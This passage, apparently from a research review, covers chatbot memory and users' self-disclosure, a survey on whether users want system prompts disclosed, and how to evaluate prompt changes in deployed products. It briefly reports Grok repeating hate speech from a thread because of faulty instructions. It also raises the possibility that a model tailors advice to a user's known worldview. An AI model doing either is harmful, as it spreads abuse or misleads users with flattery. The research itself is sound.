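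Memory may have led people to reveal more. Participants in the memory group averaged 3.34 pieces of personal information per session, compared with 3.04 in the control group (*d* = 0.25), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Their number also rose faster over the five days, yet they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. If memory does increase disclosure, the effect could reinforce itself, since each disclosure gives the next summary more to include.

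People in the survey-profile group ended the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did (*d* = 0.29), but memory had no such effect. Both kinds of information were in the system prompt, so their content and source mattered as well as their persistence.

The trial doesn't show whether a chatbot agrees more with people it has more information about. Akbulut and colleagues leave this question for future research, because a model could use information about a person's worldview to give advice that fits that worldview. The earlier experiments on user identities and personal disclosures make this plausible, but neither tested memory stored from another conversation. A direct test would store a user's mistaken opinion, ask about the same subject in a new conversation, and compare the model's answers with and without that memory.

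### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts from companies' publications and public repositories, and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the assistant's role, communication style and safety. Most (1,107) came from custom chatbots with a single purpose. The researchers then surveyed 109 people about their opinions of system prompts, using real examples from Anthropic and xAI to explain the term.

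Among participants, 43.1% already knew about such instructions, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and only 11.9% had been completely unaware of them. Participants were most comfortable with instructions about safety and least comfortable with those that gave the AI a role. They worried most about the risk of biased viewpoints.

Among respondents, 67.9% definitely wanted to see some information about system prompts, and another 21.1% wanted it in certain situations. Even so, 72.5% accepted security risks as a valid argument against disclosure. Respondents agreed less about what form disclosure should take, and the most popular choices were the complete prompt (27.0%) and a summary (22.8%).

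Asked when a product should show this information, 59.8% chose the first use and 54.6% chose system updates. A notice of each update would have helped users of Grok and Mistral's chatbot, but a notice that covered only the prompt wouldn't reveal a change of model.

Most respondents (78.9%) wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8.3% wanted to edit it without restrictions. More popular options were setting preferences (20.2%), choosing from presets (14.7%) and having the prompt adapt automatically (13.8%). Automatic adaptation resembles stored memory, which gives users influence without necessarily showing them what the model has received.

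The sample was small, and its members used AI often (44% at least daily), so the percentages may not hold for the general public. The percentages also reflect what people said they wanted just after reading about system prompts. A company could learn more by offering the full prompt and a summary in its product and counting how many people open each.

### Combining observation with experiments

The main advantage of deployed products is scale. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group the size of the *Tailored to you* trial, that would be one or two people. Researchers can observe how a model responds to many such people only in a very large product. These people may also write very differently from the simulated users in most long-conversation tests.

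However, data from many users doesn't rule out other explanations for a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65% in real use. This before-and-after figure could also reflect changes in who was using ChatGPT, what they asked or how OpenAI detected the conversations. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of difficult conversations avoid the first two problems, but they don't reflect the natural mix of users.

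A company could measure the effect of a new system prompt by giving it to randomly chosen users while everyone else kept the old one on the same model. Any consistent difference between the groups would then come from the prompt. If the change might be harmful, the company could instead replay past conversations under both prompts without showing anyone the replies. The replay would have to include the whole context. Three faulty lines in Grok's instructions led it to repeat hate speech from the thread it was replying to, and a test on isolated questions could have missed this.
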